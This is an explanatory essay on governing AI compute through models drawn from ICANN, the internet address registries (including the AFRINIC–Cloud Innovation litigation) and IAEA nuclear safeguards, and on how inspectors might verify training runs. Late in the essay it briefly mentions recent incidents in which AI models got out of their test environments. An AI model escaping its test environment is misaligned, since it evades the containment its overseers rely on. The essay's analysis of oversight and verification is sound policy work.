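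Mark Datysgeld, who commented on McElroy's article, thinks AI is very hard to control from any one place because it has no root. Whoever took control of the naming system's single root could impose rules on everyone, but people can copy a model's weights, retrain it and run it where they like. He suggests looking for other chokepoints, including the supply of compute, though he doubts they will restrict AI enough. He is right about small models, many of which run on an ordinary graphics card. His doubts are less convincing for frontier training, which still takes huge numbers of chips.

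TSMC, which makes almost all of those chips, is the closest equivalent in computing power to the internet's root. A non-profit could use TSMC's position to control access only if TSMC and the chip designers agreed by contract not to supply anyone the non-profit rejected. They would have to turn away paying customers, whereas internet providers give up almost nothing by using ICANN's list. The US government would also have to accept a private body deciding who gets chips that US export law already covers.

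### Mok and Bekele on ICANN's record

Sophia Bekele, whose company DotConnectAfrica had applied to run .africa, replied sharply to Mok's article in March 2026. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, she argues that ICANN's independent reviews rarely help the people who win them. Her company won a ruling that ICANN's board had broken the organization's bylaws, but never got the domain. Dot Registry won its case and an order for ICANN to pay $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still denied its applications for .inc, .llc and .llp. In a dispute over .persiangulf, the panel dismissed the case after eleven years because the claimant company had not legally existed since 2018.

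Bekele has a stake in the subject and chose her own examples. She also accuses ICANN's staff of misconduct in the .africa case, and by her own account no trial tested that evidence. But the rulings are public, and they reveal a weakness, because a party can convince a panel that the board acted wrongly and still not get the domain. Bekele puts the legal fees for one review in the millions of dollars, which few civil society groups could pay.

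Mok and Bekele disagree less than her reply suggests. She thought he had recommended ICANN as a model for AI, but he answered that he had meant the opposite. As evidence, she quoted his LinkedIn post from July 2024, but its sentence about ICANN as a "potential model" matches Altman's op-ed of that month word for word, so Mok was probably quoting Altman. Mok accepts that her examples are true and that civil society's part in ICANN is far from perfect, but he argues that ICANN at least included civil society from the beginning, which he says nobody has done in AI governance. Bekele wants a new institution that can examine staff conduct as well as board decisions, and in which developing countries help write the rules.

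ICANN has to defend itself before outside arbitrators, and it sometimes loses. Even a flawed review of this kind may be better than what chip buyers have now. A foreign company on the US Entity List can ask the officials who put it there to take it off, but American law exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review.

Fast reviews would matter more for compute than for domain names. If recent growth continued, the largest AI data centre at the end of a two-year review would be roughly eleven times the size of the largest at the start. A developer that won its review might find that its planned cluster was no longer worth building.

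### Mueller's case for self-governance

Mueller is more favourable to ICANN than either of them. According to Georgia Tech's summary of his 2025 book, he argues that people outside government can run critical infrastructure responsibly and largely protect it from conflicts between states. The Russian domains are good evidence for this. If the Commerce Department had still been approving changes to the root in March 2022, Ukraine could have taken its request to Washington, and an American refusal would have been a political decision about the war.

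Mueller also distrusts the alternatives. He expects states to use AI as a weapon or for surveillance, and in his interview with Hendrix he called the UN irrelevant to the main debates about digital policy. He argues in the abstract of *Rethinking AI Governance* (2025) that many plans to govern AI are unworkable or would concentrate power to an extraordinary degree. That criticism applies to any body that could switch off large clusters, including a private one.

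But he doesn't claim that ICANN's methods would be enough. He told Hendrix that private multistakeholder institutions do not seem able to impose "hard forms of regulation", and that he did not know where the answer would come from. He also conceded that taking part takes time and money, so specialists and the businesses with most at stake tend to dominate. That problem would be severe for computing power, since five companies own most of the world's supply.

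Altman's thinking has moved away from ICANN. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he now wants an American-led forum that makes AI available to the nations and companies that take part and follow its rules. ICANN keeps Russia in the root however Russia behaves, but Altman's forum would use access as a reward and so would need the power to withhold it. A country shut out of an American-led forum would have little reason to consider it neutral.

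ICANN's independence, technical competence and open procedures would be most useful for tasks where everyone benefits from a shared standard. For example, chips could carry unique identification numbers in a common format, so that export records in Malaysia could be matched to import records in China. Developers and regulators could also agree on a single method for counting the FLOP in a training run. Engineers from rival countries have worked together on comparable internet standards for decades, and a non-profit could publish these standards without any government's permission. Smugglers would still leave their chips unregistered, and customs officers would have to find them.

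## The regional registries that ration internet addresses

Five non-profits, the regional internet registries, give out the numerical addresses computers use on the internet. Addresses in the older format are scarce, so the registries have to decide who gets them and sometimes turn applicants down. This makes them a closer model for governing compute than ICANN, which can add names to its list almost without limit. The registries attracted little public attention until 2021, when a member of the African registry, AFRINIC, sued it in Mauritius over 6.3 million addresses. The dispute left AFRINIC without a working board for three years, and the courts had not settled it by December 2026.

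### How a registry judged need

The older version of the Internet Protocol, IPv4, uses addresses with 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion (2^32) addresses. The newer version, IPv6, uses 128 digits and has far more addresses than anyone needs, but many networks and services still depend on IPv4.

IANA, ICANN's record-keeping arm, gave each registry large blocks of addresses. The registries then gave smaller blocks to internet providers, companies and universities. An application went roughly like this:

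1. An internet provider in Ghana sends the registry a plan of its network, including the number of customers and devices it has now and expects to have in a year.
2. The registry's staff check the plan and may ask for evidence, such as invoices for equipment.
3. They decide how large a block the plan justifies. Under a common guideline from 1996, a new network should use 25% of its addresses immediately and 50% within a year. Block sizes are powers of two, so a provider that needs 2,100 addresses now and 4,200 in a year could get 8,192.
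4. The provider signs a contract, pays an annual fee and appears in the public register as the holder.
5. If the provider later wants another block, it normally has to show that it has used about 80% of the first.

Many of the largest holders, including the US Department of Defense, never faced this test because they got their addresses in the internet's early years. *IP Addresses Through 2025* (Huston, 2026) reports that in 2021 a network using the department's addresses suddenly announced about 5% of the world's IPv4 addresses, most of them previously idle. That is more than AFRINIC has allocated to all of Africa. American organisations hold 4.7 addresses per person in the country, while Indian organisations hold 0.03.

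Huston is chief scientist at APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry, and he has criticised this waste for a long time. In *IPv4 address markets* (2021) he quotes his own complaint from 1994 that poor management of the pool was doing more than exhaustion itself to make a new protocol necessary. His 2026 article also gives the shares in this table:

| Registry | Main region | Share of allocated IPv4 addresses, January 2026 | End of normal allocation |
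|---|---|---|---|
| ARIN | United States and Canada | 45% | September 2015 |
| APNIC | Asia-Pacific | 24% | April 2011 |
| RIPE NCC | Europe and the Middle East | 23% | September 2012 |
| LACNIC | Latin America | 5% | June 2014 |
| AFRINIC | Africa | 3% | April 2017 |

### Running out

In February 2011 IANA gave each of the five registries one of its last five blocks of 16.8 million addresses. After that, the registries had only their own stocks. As these ran low, every applicant faced the same small limit, so the number of addresses an applicant could justify mattered much less. AFRINIC has given out blocks of about 1,000 addresses since January 2020. RIPE NCC ran out in November 2019 and now keeps a waiting list, from which a new member can get 256 recovered addresses when they become available. At the end of 2025 the five registries together had 3.9 million addresses available, about 0.1%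 of the number already allocated.

The registries also let holders transfer addresses to each other, which in practice means selling them. The last price below comes from Ipregistry's *The IPv4 Market at Mid-2026* (2026). The others come from Huston, who uses data from the broker IPv4.Global.

| Period | Typical price per address |
|---|---|
| Before 2016 | just under $10 |
| 2019 to mid-2020 | $20–25 |
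| End of 2021 | $45–60 |
| End of 2023 | $26–40 |
| Early January 2026 | $22 |
| First half of 2026 | $20 |

Supporters of the market expected high prices to bring idle addresses back into use. Huston thinks it has not done this very well. The share of allocated addresses that no network announces has fallen from 38% in 2003 to about 16%, but two of the largest drops came when the Defense Department's addresses were announced and when Amazon announced 81 million in December 2024. The market also made it profitable to exaggerate one's needs. Between 2019 and 2021 some holders seem to have kept newly allocated addresses for the minimum period of about two years and then sold them.

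Engineers did more than the registries or the market to relieve the shortage. Many devices can share one public address, and Huston estimates that more than 30 billion devices now use about 3 billion addresses. Sharing and IPv6 reduced demand and probably contributed to the fall in prices after 2021.

### Cloud Innovation's 6.3 million addresses

AFRINIC still had plenty of addresses when other registries were running out. Between July 2013 and 2016 it issued four blocks totaling 6,291,456 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company led by the businessman Lu Heng, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*. This was roughly 6% of everything AFRINIC has allocated. It accounts for most of the 68.5 addresses per person listed for Seychelles in Huston's data, against a world average of 0.45. At late 2021 prices, the holding would have been worth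 about $280–380 million if Cloud Innovation could have sold it freely.

In June 2020 AFRINIC told Cloud Innovation that the company had broken its contract, partly by leasing addresses to customers outside Africa. Larus, a Hong Kong company that Lu also owns, leases addresses to customers including China Telecom. AFRINIC was checking its records more closely at the time because of a scandal that had nothing to do with Cloud Innovation. It had dismissed a senior employee over the scandal, in which an audit found that 4.1 million other addresses had been misappropriated or compromised.

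AFRINIC bases its case on its standard contract. CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa’s 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses* explains that the contract gives members the right to use addresses but not to own them, and only for a demonstrated need. A member that breaks the contract may have to return its addresses. ICANN agrees that addresses are a public trust and that a registry should distribute them according to policy.

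Cloud Innovation denies breaking any rules and went to court to keep its membership and its addresses, which its customers' networks depend on. Lu and a lobby group associated with him also argue that addresses should be private property that owners can sell and lease without restriction. Their argument has some merit, because other registries already let members sell addresses for millions of dollars, and an owner would not have to justify its need again years later. But Cloud Innovation got its addresses through a system based on need and did not pay a market price for them.

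The evidence that most of the addresses were in use outside Africa is fairly strong. ARIN studied internet routes in 2021 and found that the overwhelming majority of the addresses were used abroad, with many of the routes coming from networks in Hong Kong and the United States. In November 2026 CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* linked Cloud Innovation to 81% of the AFRINIC addresses that new measurements had found abroad. This does not mean that 81% of the company's own addresses were abroad. Routing data is also an imperfect guide to where addresses are used, since the network that announces an address may be far from the person using it. Even perfect data would not settle whether use abroad broke the contract, which the courts have yet to decide.

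### Frozen accounts and a missing board

Cloud Innovation won a temporary injunction in March 2021, but a judge lifted it on 7 July. AFRINIC then moved to take back the addresses, but within about a week it had to promise the court that it would leave them in place during an appeal. On 23 July Cloud Innovation obtained an order freezing up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts. AFRINIC had less than that, so it lost access to all its money until a judge ended the freeze on 15 October.

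AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists 59 proceedings up to October 2023, and Cloud Innovation started more than half of them. They include a claim for $1.8 billion, a defamation claim for $80 million and an attempt to seize all 6.9 million of AFRINIC's unused addresses, which the court rejected within days. AFRINIC (2026) calls the company's proceedings frivolous and vexatious, but a judge had already rejected that description in July 2022, finding that the lawsuits were a response to the registry's determination to end Cloud Innovation's membership. Lu also won a libel case against *The Daily Telegraph* over an article that claimed, among other things, that he was trying to bring about AFRINIC's collapse.

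The litigation also disrupted AFRINIC's board elections. In June 2022 the Supreme Court of Mauritius ruled that the board was invalid because it lacked a quorum, and the remaining directors could not hold an election without one. The chief executive's contract expired that November, and nobody could renew it. AFRINIC's staff kept the register running but nearly went unpaid. In September 2023, at Cloud Innovation's request, the court appointed a receiver, an official who runs a troubled company, and told him to hold an election within six months.

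A former director appealed against the receivership on AFRINIC's behalf, which delayed the election by a year. Wilberforce Chambers, a set of London barristers, explains that Cloud Innovation successfully defended the receivership by arguing that AFRINIC had no lawfully appointed directors and needed an election to appoint them. The registries' joint body reports that the court rejected the appeal on 15 October 2024 (NRO, 2024).

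The election finally took place in June 2025. Several members who came to vote in person found that someone had already voted for them, using powers of attorney that the members said were fraudulent. The receiver stopped the voting on 23 June and annulled the election three days later. A second election in September succeeded. Smart Africa, an alliance led by African governments, had endorsed seven of the eight new directors, so governments had considerable influence over a nominally private body.

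### The petition to dissolve AFRINIC

After the failed election, Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC. It argued that liquidation was the only way to protect the networks that depended on the registry, and that the court could supervise a handover of its services. AFRINIC's new board saw the petition as part of an attempt to paralyse the registry. ICANN had already told the receiver that, if necessary, it could appoint an emergency replacement. In May 2026 the court let ICANN join the case. ICANN argues that a liquidator cannot distribute the addresses because they are not AFRINIC's assets.

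In July 2025 the prime minister of Mauritius put AFRINIC under government oversight by making it a "declared company", and the president appointed a judge to investigate it. Cloud Innovation won a temporary injunction against the investigation, and the judge withdrew in August.

By late 2026 AFRINIC had a board and was allocating addresses again, but it was still in receivership. It was also arguing with Cloud Innovation over who counted as a member. AFRINIC's customers are "resource members", but a member on the official company register may have the right under company law to vote and appoint directors. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that an entry dated 9 October gave Cloud Innovation this second status. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025. AFRINIC cites an oral ruling of 19 June 2025 that called Cloud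 Innovation simply a resource member, and its receiver demanded on 29 October that the registrar remove the entry.

CircleID reports, citing an unnamed judge, that the petition to dissolve AFRINIC should return to court in February 2027. No published order confirms the date.

### How far the comparison goes

The registries could ration addresses because they received them before anyone else did. A compute coordinator would start with no chips, while companies already own millions. But cloud companies have to keep buying newer chips, so a coordinator that controlled the supply could still withhold those. IPv4 addresses, by contrast, do not wear out, so AFRINIC has almost nothing left to offer a member that already holds 6.3 million.

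If a registry removes a holder from its register, other networks may stop accepting the holder's routes, which would make the addresses useless. A chip works just as well after a compute coordinator deletes its entry, so the coordinator would again depend on chipmakers and cloud providers to act.

Need is also harder to define for compute than for addresses. A registry can count an internet provider's customers, but almost any AI developer can describe a sensible use for ten times the chips it has. Small equal rations wouldn't help much either. A new internet provider can serve many customers with 1,000 shared addresses, but dividing the world's chips equally would leave nobody with enough for a frontier training run. Public supercomputing centres avoid part of this problem by having experts judge the merit of each project.

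AFRINIC's experience also suggests that use is hard to monitor after allocation. It challenged Cloud Innovation about seven years after issuing the first block, when the company had customers and a strong reason to fight. Outsiders could at least see which networks were announcing the addresses. The use of chips isn't publicly visible in this way, so a coordinator would need billing records, location checks or inspections to learn as much. A coordinator would be wise to specify in the original contract where the chips may be, who may rent them and what happens if the owner refuses an inspection.

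Courts pose a more serious problem. Tanaka (2026) points out that AFRINIC serves a whole continent but is a Mauritian company with no international immunity, so a single national court could freeze its money. A non-profit that restricted compute would have much richer opponents, who could lose billions of dollars if it refused them a large cluster. It would need reserves that no single court could freeze, and another body ready to take over its work.

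Immunity from lawsuits would solve part of this problem. In July 2022 the registries' joint body asked Mauritius to recognise AFRINIC as an international organisation. But the same courts also ended the freeze, protected AFRINIC's unused addresses and appointed the receiver who eventually held a successful election. If AFRINIC had been immune, its members might have had nobody to turn to when its board stopped working. A compute coordinator with immunity would therefore need an independent tribunal that could overrule the board and order new elections.

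## The International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for inspecting data centres

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. Its powers come from treaties between states, as does its immunity from national courts, which AFRINIC lacked. AI executives, academics and the UN's secretary-general have suggested an equivalent for AI, whose inspectors would visit data centres. The IAEA is good at detecting missing nuclear material, but it has no power to recover it.

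### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

States founded the IAEA in 1957, and about 180 now belong to it. It is an autonomous organisation within the UN system, with headquarters in Vienna and a board of 35 member states. The agency's word for its accounting, monitoring and inspection is "safeguards". At a plant that makes reactor fuel, they work roughly like this:

1. The government gives the agency the plant's design and a list of the nuclear material there, then reports every delivery and shipment.
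2. About once a year the operator takes stock of everything in the plant.
3. Inspectors compare the result with the books. They count and weigh a random selection of items and send samples to a laboratory.
4. They put numbered seals on containers and leave cameras running, so that they can tell later whether anyone has opened or moved something.
5. If the figures don't match, the agency asks the government for an explanation. If the board finds that the country has broken its agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

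The accounting in step 3 comes down to one calculation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The difference between the nuclear material in a plant's records and the amount inspectors find should be zero. At a power station it usually is, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. Plants that handle powders and liquids always have some measurement error, so the IAEA has to decide how much missing material is cause for concern. Its threshold is a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that could go almost straight into a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss of that amount within about a month.

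Detecting theft by measuring the material is difficult at the largest plants. Suppose a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel and measures it to within 1%. The error could be as much as 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The agency relies on its seals, cameras and samples to detect thefts too small to show up in the measurements.

Nuclear safeguards are cheap. The agency spends roughly €160 million a year on them, out of a regular budget of a little over €400 million, and this pays for about 3,000 inspections and other visits. That €160 million would buy some 6,000 H100 chips at an illustrative price of $30,000 each.

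For a long time, inspectors checked little beyond what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and look for traces of nuclear work. About 140 countries have accepted it.

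### North Korea's plutonium

In its first declaration to the agency, in May 1992, North Korea admitted to separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. Inspectors took samples at the plant and tested this claim chemically. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in several batches over about three years.

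American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to contain undeclared waste. When the agency asked to visit them in February 1993, North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board found it in breach on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council.

So the inspectors had caught a very secretive government within a year. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider and imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994, but it collapsed in 2002 and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

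The United States and China, the two countries with the most computing power, both have a veto in the UN Security Council. If an AI agency reported breaches to the Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, either country could block any penalty against itself.

### What countries get for letting inspectors in

Countries accept inspection because of a bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. A country without nuclear weapons promises never to acquire them and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, it has a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the other members promise to help it develop that technology. The idea of this bargain goes back to Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in 1953.

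The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. In exchange, they made a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. They accept safeguards voluntarily, and the agency inspects only a few of their plants.

Countries that export nuclear technology decide whether to refuse a buyer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material involved is under safeguards. Since 1992 the main exporters have generally required safeguards on all nuclear material in the buyer's country, with an exception for India since 2008. The agency gives exporters the evidence they need to decide whether to sell, but it cannot block a sale itself.

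### OpenAI's proposal of May 2023

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. It could track compute and energy use to find projects to inspect. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and countries could then put them into law.

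The proposal doesn't say what the threshold should be, how the authority would get into a data centre, or what would happen to a country that refused. It also gives the authority more power than the IAEA has. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors and decide which ones may run.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres also proposed an equivalent of the IAEA, while Altman has suggested an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. A commission could refuse a company permission to train a model, and its decision would be legally binding, whereas an agency like the IAEA would report that a country had let the company train it.

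### Belfield's two institutions

Belfield, who wrote his 2024 paper at Cambridge and now works at Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed plan for combining inspection with a power to refuse. His International AI Agency would do the IAEA's job. It would promote research and share the benefits of AI, and also develop safeguards and monitor whether countries kept to them. His Secure Chips Agreement would do the job of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by allowing only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards to import the best AI chips. Each would grow in phases:

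| Phase | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the first evaluations of frontier models | Give every advanced chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry |
| 2 | Develop the international network of government AI safety institutes | Follow chips from owner to owner and audit them at random |
| 3 | Develop safeguards through the AI summits | Add security features to the chips |
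| 4 | Start monitoring whether countries comply | Use the agreement to reinforce the agency's safeguards |
| 5 | Try out audits and inspections of data centres | |

National regulators would do most of the oversight, and the agency would check that they did it properly. A developer would tell its own government before a large training run, and later would have to submit a risk assessment, just as the operator of a nuclear plant has to argue that the plant is safe. If a developer refused oversight, the government could stop it from accumulating enough chips for a frontier run. Belfield expects the agency to deal with only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, so it could be fairly small.

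Governments have made some progress on the left-hand column. Several test frontier models, and their institutes have worked together in a network since November 2024. But the network shares testing methods and has no inspectors, and the AI summits have produced declarations rather than safeguards. The US Chip Security Act would introduce some of the chip tracking from the first two phases, but only for the US government's benefit.

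The plan leaves open what China would get in return for accepting inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country that accepts inspection has a right to civilian nuclear technology. Under Belfield's agreement, a country would need to comply before it could import advanced chips, but it isn't clear that complying would be enough. If compliance guaranteed access, the United States would have to give up its policy of keeping the best Nvidia chips from China. Otherwise, China would be letting foreign inspectors into its data centres and getting very little for it. The offer should appeal more to countries such as Malaysia and Poland, which want a more reliable supply of American chips.

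### A treaty that stops at 10^24 FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants inspection for a different purpose, which is to stop companies from building a superintelligent AI that its researchers think would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the United States and China would lead.

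The draft has these limits:

- It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much.
- Developers must declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and let the treaty's inspectors monitor them.
- Further training of an existing model may use at most 10^23 FLOP.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility.

The cluster limit is low so that cheating would take a long time. At 35% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 5.6 × 10^15 FLOP per second. They would take three weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and more than five and a half years to reach 10^24. The cluster of 100,000 H100s from the earlier examples would reach 10^24 in about eight hours.

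With such a low limit, small clusters are nearly useless for breaking the treaty, but they are also very hard to find. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and use about 20 kilowatts, which wouldn't stand out in an office building. On Epoch AI's figures, the world has roughly 22 million H100-equivalents, enough in principle for 1.4 million clusters of that size, which is more than inspectors could search for. The draft therefore calls for governments to gather the chips into monitored facilities and for the production of new ones to be monitored.

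MIRI also wants to restrict research into more efficient training, since better algorithms would let a permitted training run produce a more dangerous model. This restriction follows logically from the limits on training runs, but it would be the hardest part to inspect, because counting the chips in a building doesn't show an inspector what a researcher has worked out at home.

### The US-Chinese proposals of September 2026

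An American and a Chinese security expert, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, made more modest proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. They published it in September 2026, before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Both take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

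According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack by the US or China on the other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same term for different amounts of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

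The "safeguards" in that headline are closer to the Cold War hotline than to IAEA safeguards. The proposals are about how armed forces use AI, so counting chips would not help enforce them. If an AI system attacked a Chinese power grid, China could not tell from the attack whether an American officer had ordered it or the system had malfunctioned, but a hotline would at least let China ask.

### What an inspector could check

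Chips are easier to count than plutonium because, like fuel assemblies, they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. An inspector could therefore use the IAEA's formula without any measurement error. The number of chips at the last visit, plus deliveries and minus removals, should equal the number there now. The inspector could check a sample instead of every chip. If a data centre had declared 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them were missing, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. The signed replies that chips send in a location check could speed up these checks.

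An inspector could then read the electricity meters. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, so 100,000 of them should use about 140 megawatts. If the site used 200 megawatts, the inspector could ask its operator to explain the difference. Power readings are less useful for detecting a small job at a large site. Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or less than 0.02% of the power of Colossus 2. Nobody has published figures on how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

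The network links between chips show whether they could train one large model together. The revoked American executive order covered clusters only if their networks exceeded 100 gigabits per second. A treaty could require a data centre to divide its chips into small groups with slow connections between them. An inspector could trace the cables, but she would need seals or monitoring equipment to know that nobody had added faster ones after she left.

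An inspector would learn the most from records of workloads. Software that detects training from power use and network traffic could also help, at least where the owner cooperates. Belfield mentions another method, in which the inspector sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that replies late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector learns nothing about the work, which should make the method easier for companies to accept.

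A developer could also keep a log of a training run, with copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The inspector would choose a few stretches of the log at random, run the same training steps on her own chips and compare the results. If 5% of the log were false, checking 60 stretches would find a false one 95% of the time. But these checks would only show that the declared run took place. The developer may have done another run on chips that the log doesn't mention.

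To find an undeclared run, an inspector would have to account for all the computing the site could have done. Suppose the operator of a cluster of 100,000 H100s reports 35% utilisation over 90 days. If the true figure was 40%, the missing computation comes to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The IAEA has the same problem with large plutonium plants, because a small error in a very large total can hide the whole quantity the inspector is looking for.

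| What to check | Method | What people have shown so far |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Serial numbers or signed replies | Works when the owner cooperates, though Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed left a gap of 50,000 |
| Power use | Meters | Works for rough estimates, with no published rate of false alarms |
| Network links | Tracing cables, monitoring traffic | Inspectors can see cables, but secure monitoring devices need development |
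| Type of work | Software that recognises training | 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, with no systematic test against cheats |
| Details of a declared run | Repeating parts of it | Small research experiments |

In the RAND report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about combining these methods. They identify six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat all six at once. But they also warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent. As of December 2026, an agency could therefore count chips, read meters and interview staff, but it could not prove what a hostile government's cluster had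 been computing.

### Plutonium, chips and models

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The comparison attracted a lot of criticism in 2026. One of the broadest critiques was a Foreign Affairs article, which Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises in Romanian and Minval Politika translates into Russian. The article argues that nuclear material is far easier to trace than AI components, that private companies lead AI while states built the bomb, and that AI has uses in almost every industry.

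Trained models are hard to trace, but chips mostly aren't, because so few companies make them. A trained model is a file, and one with a trillion weights at one byte each would fit on a one-terabyte drive. Copying it leaves the original and every chip in place, so there is no gap in the accounts as there is when plutonium is stolen. Inspectors would have to act before or during training, because counting chips afterwards wouldn't bring a copied model back.

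In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the nuclear comparison raises false hopes of stopping models from spreading and draws attention to weapons and away from economic uses. A nuclear inspector can measure how close a country is to a weapon, because fuel for most power stations contains less than 5% uranium-235 and a bomb usually needs about 90%. No instrument can make a comparable measurement of a training run, and an inspector would have as much trouble as a cloud provider in working out its purpose.

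A compute threshold partly answers this objection by exempting ordinary users. Someone training a model to read X-rays would not be inspected if the limit were 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would affect many universities and small companies, so Horowitz and Kahn's argument is stronger against it.

Private ownership seems less of an obstacle than the critics suggest. The IAEA already inspects plants that belong to companies, because governments sign the agreements and oblige their companies to comply. A stronger objection, which Gibbons makes in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, is that the head of an AI company can release a powerful model to the public. Two experts she quotes find nothing comparable in the nuclear world. An agency that inspected only training would have no say in such a release.

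### Did inspection stop the bomb?

The Foreign Affairs article also questions whether the nuclear system deserves its reputation. In 1963 President Kennedy expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. But South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, Israel bombed Iraq's and Syria's, and Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb would cost too much. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted a bomb badly enough to build one anyway. Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation* adds that about two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge.

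The inspectors probably account for only part of this restraint. They gave governments that wanted to apply pressure a good reason to do so, and they reassured the neighbours of countries that had nothing to hide. For AI, the pressure would have to come from the countries that control the chip supply, as in the agreement Belfield designed.

A former nuclear war planner who defends the nuclear model reads the history in much the same way. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), he calls the IAEA "an export-and-safeguards system, not a magic wand". He accepts that people can copy an AI model's weights, so he would restrict exports of advanced chips and training clusters, and write treaties about things outsiders can observe, such as compute thresholds and military deployments. He also warns against freezing American development while China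 continues. His position would rule out most of what MIRI wants unless China signed as well.

The critics have a stronger argument about political will. The Foreign Affairs article points out that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Recent incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments alarmed Washington but did no large-scale damage, so the article argues that such incidents alone probably won't be enough to sustain support for inspections. Even after Hiroshima, it took 12 years to set up the IAEA and 25 to bring the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force. The largest AI data centres will change in size much sooner than that.

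### Inspecting the United States and China

A close copy of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would exempt the leading powers, as the original does. With the United States and China exempt, inspectors could inspect less than a fifth of the world's AI compute, which might help against smuggling but would do nothing about the training runs that worry OpenAI's founders, Belfield or MIRI.

Getting inspectors into American and Chinese data centres would be much harder. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban was technically almost impossible, partly because the most advanced work may be secret. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. American companies would also worry that an inspector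 might take their secrets to a competitor. The IAEA has rules on confidentiality, and a country can reject individual inspectors, but the value of a model's weights would strain those rules more.

The nuclear powers eventually inspected each other, under arms control treaties rather than IAEA safeguards. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union differed on a complete ban on nuclear tests only over how many on-site inspections each side would allow in a year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. Unable to agree, that summer they banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance. Underground tests continued. A first agreement on AI could make the same compromise by covering only the very large data centres that satellites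 can already find.

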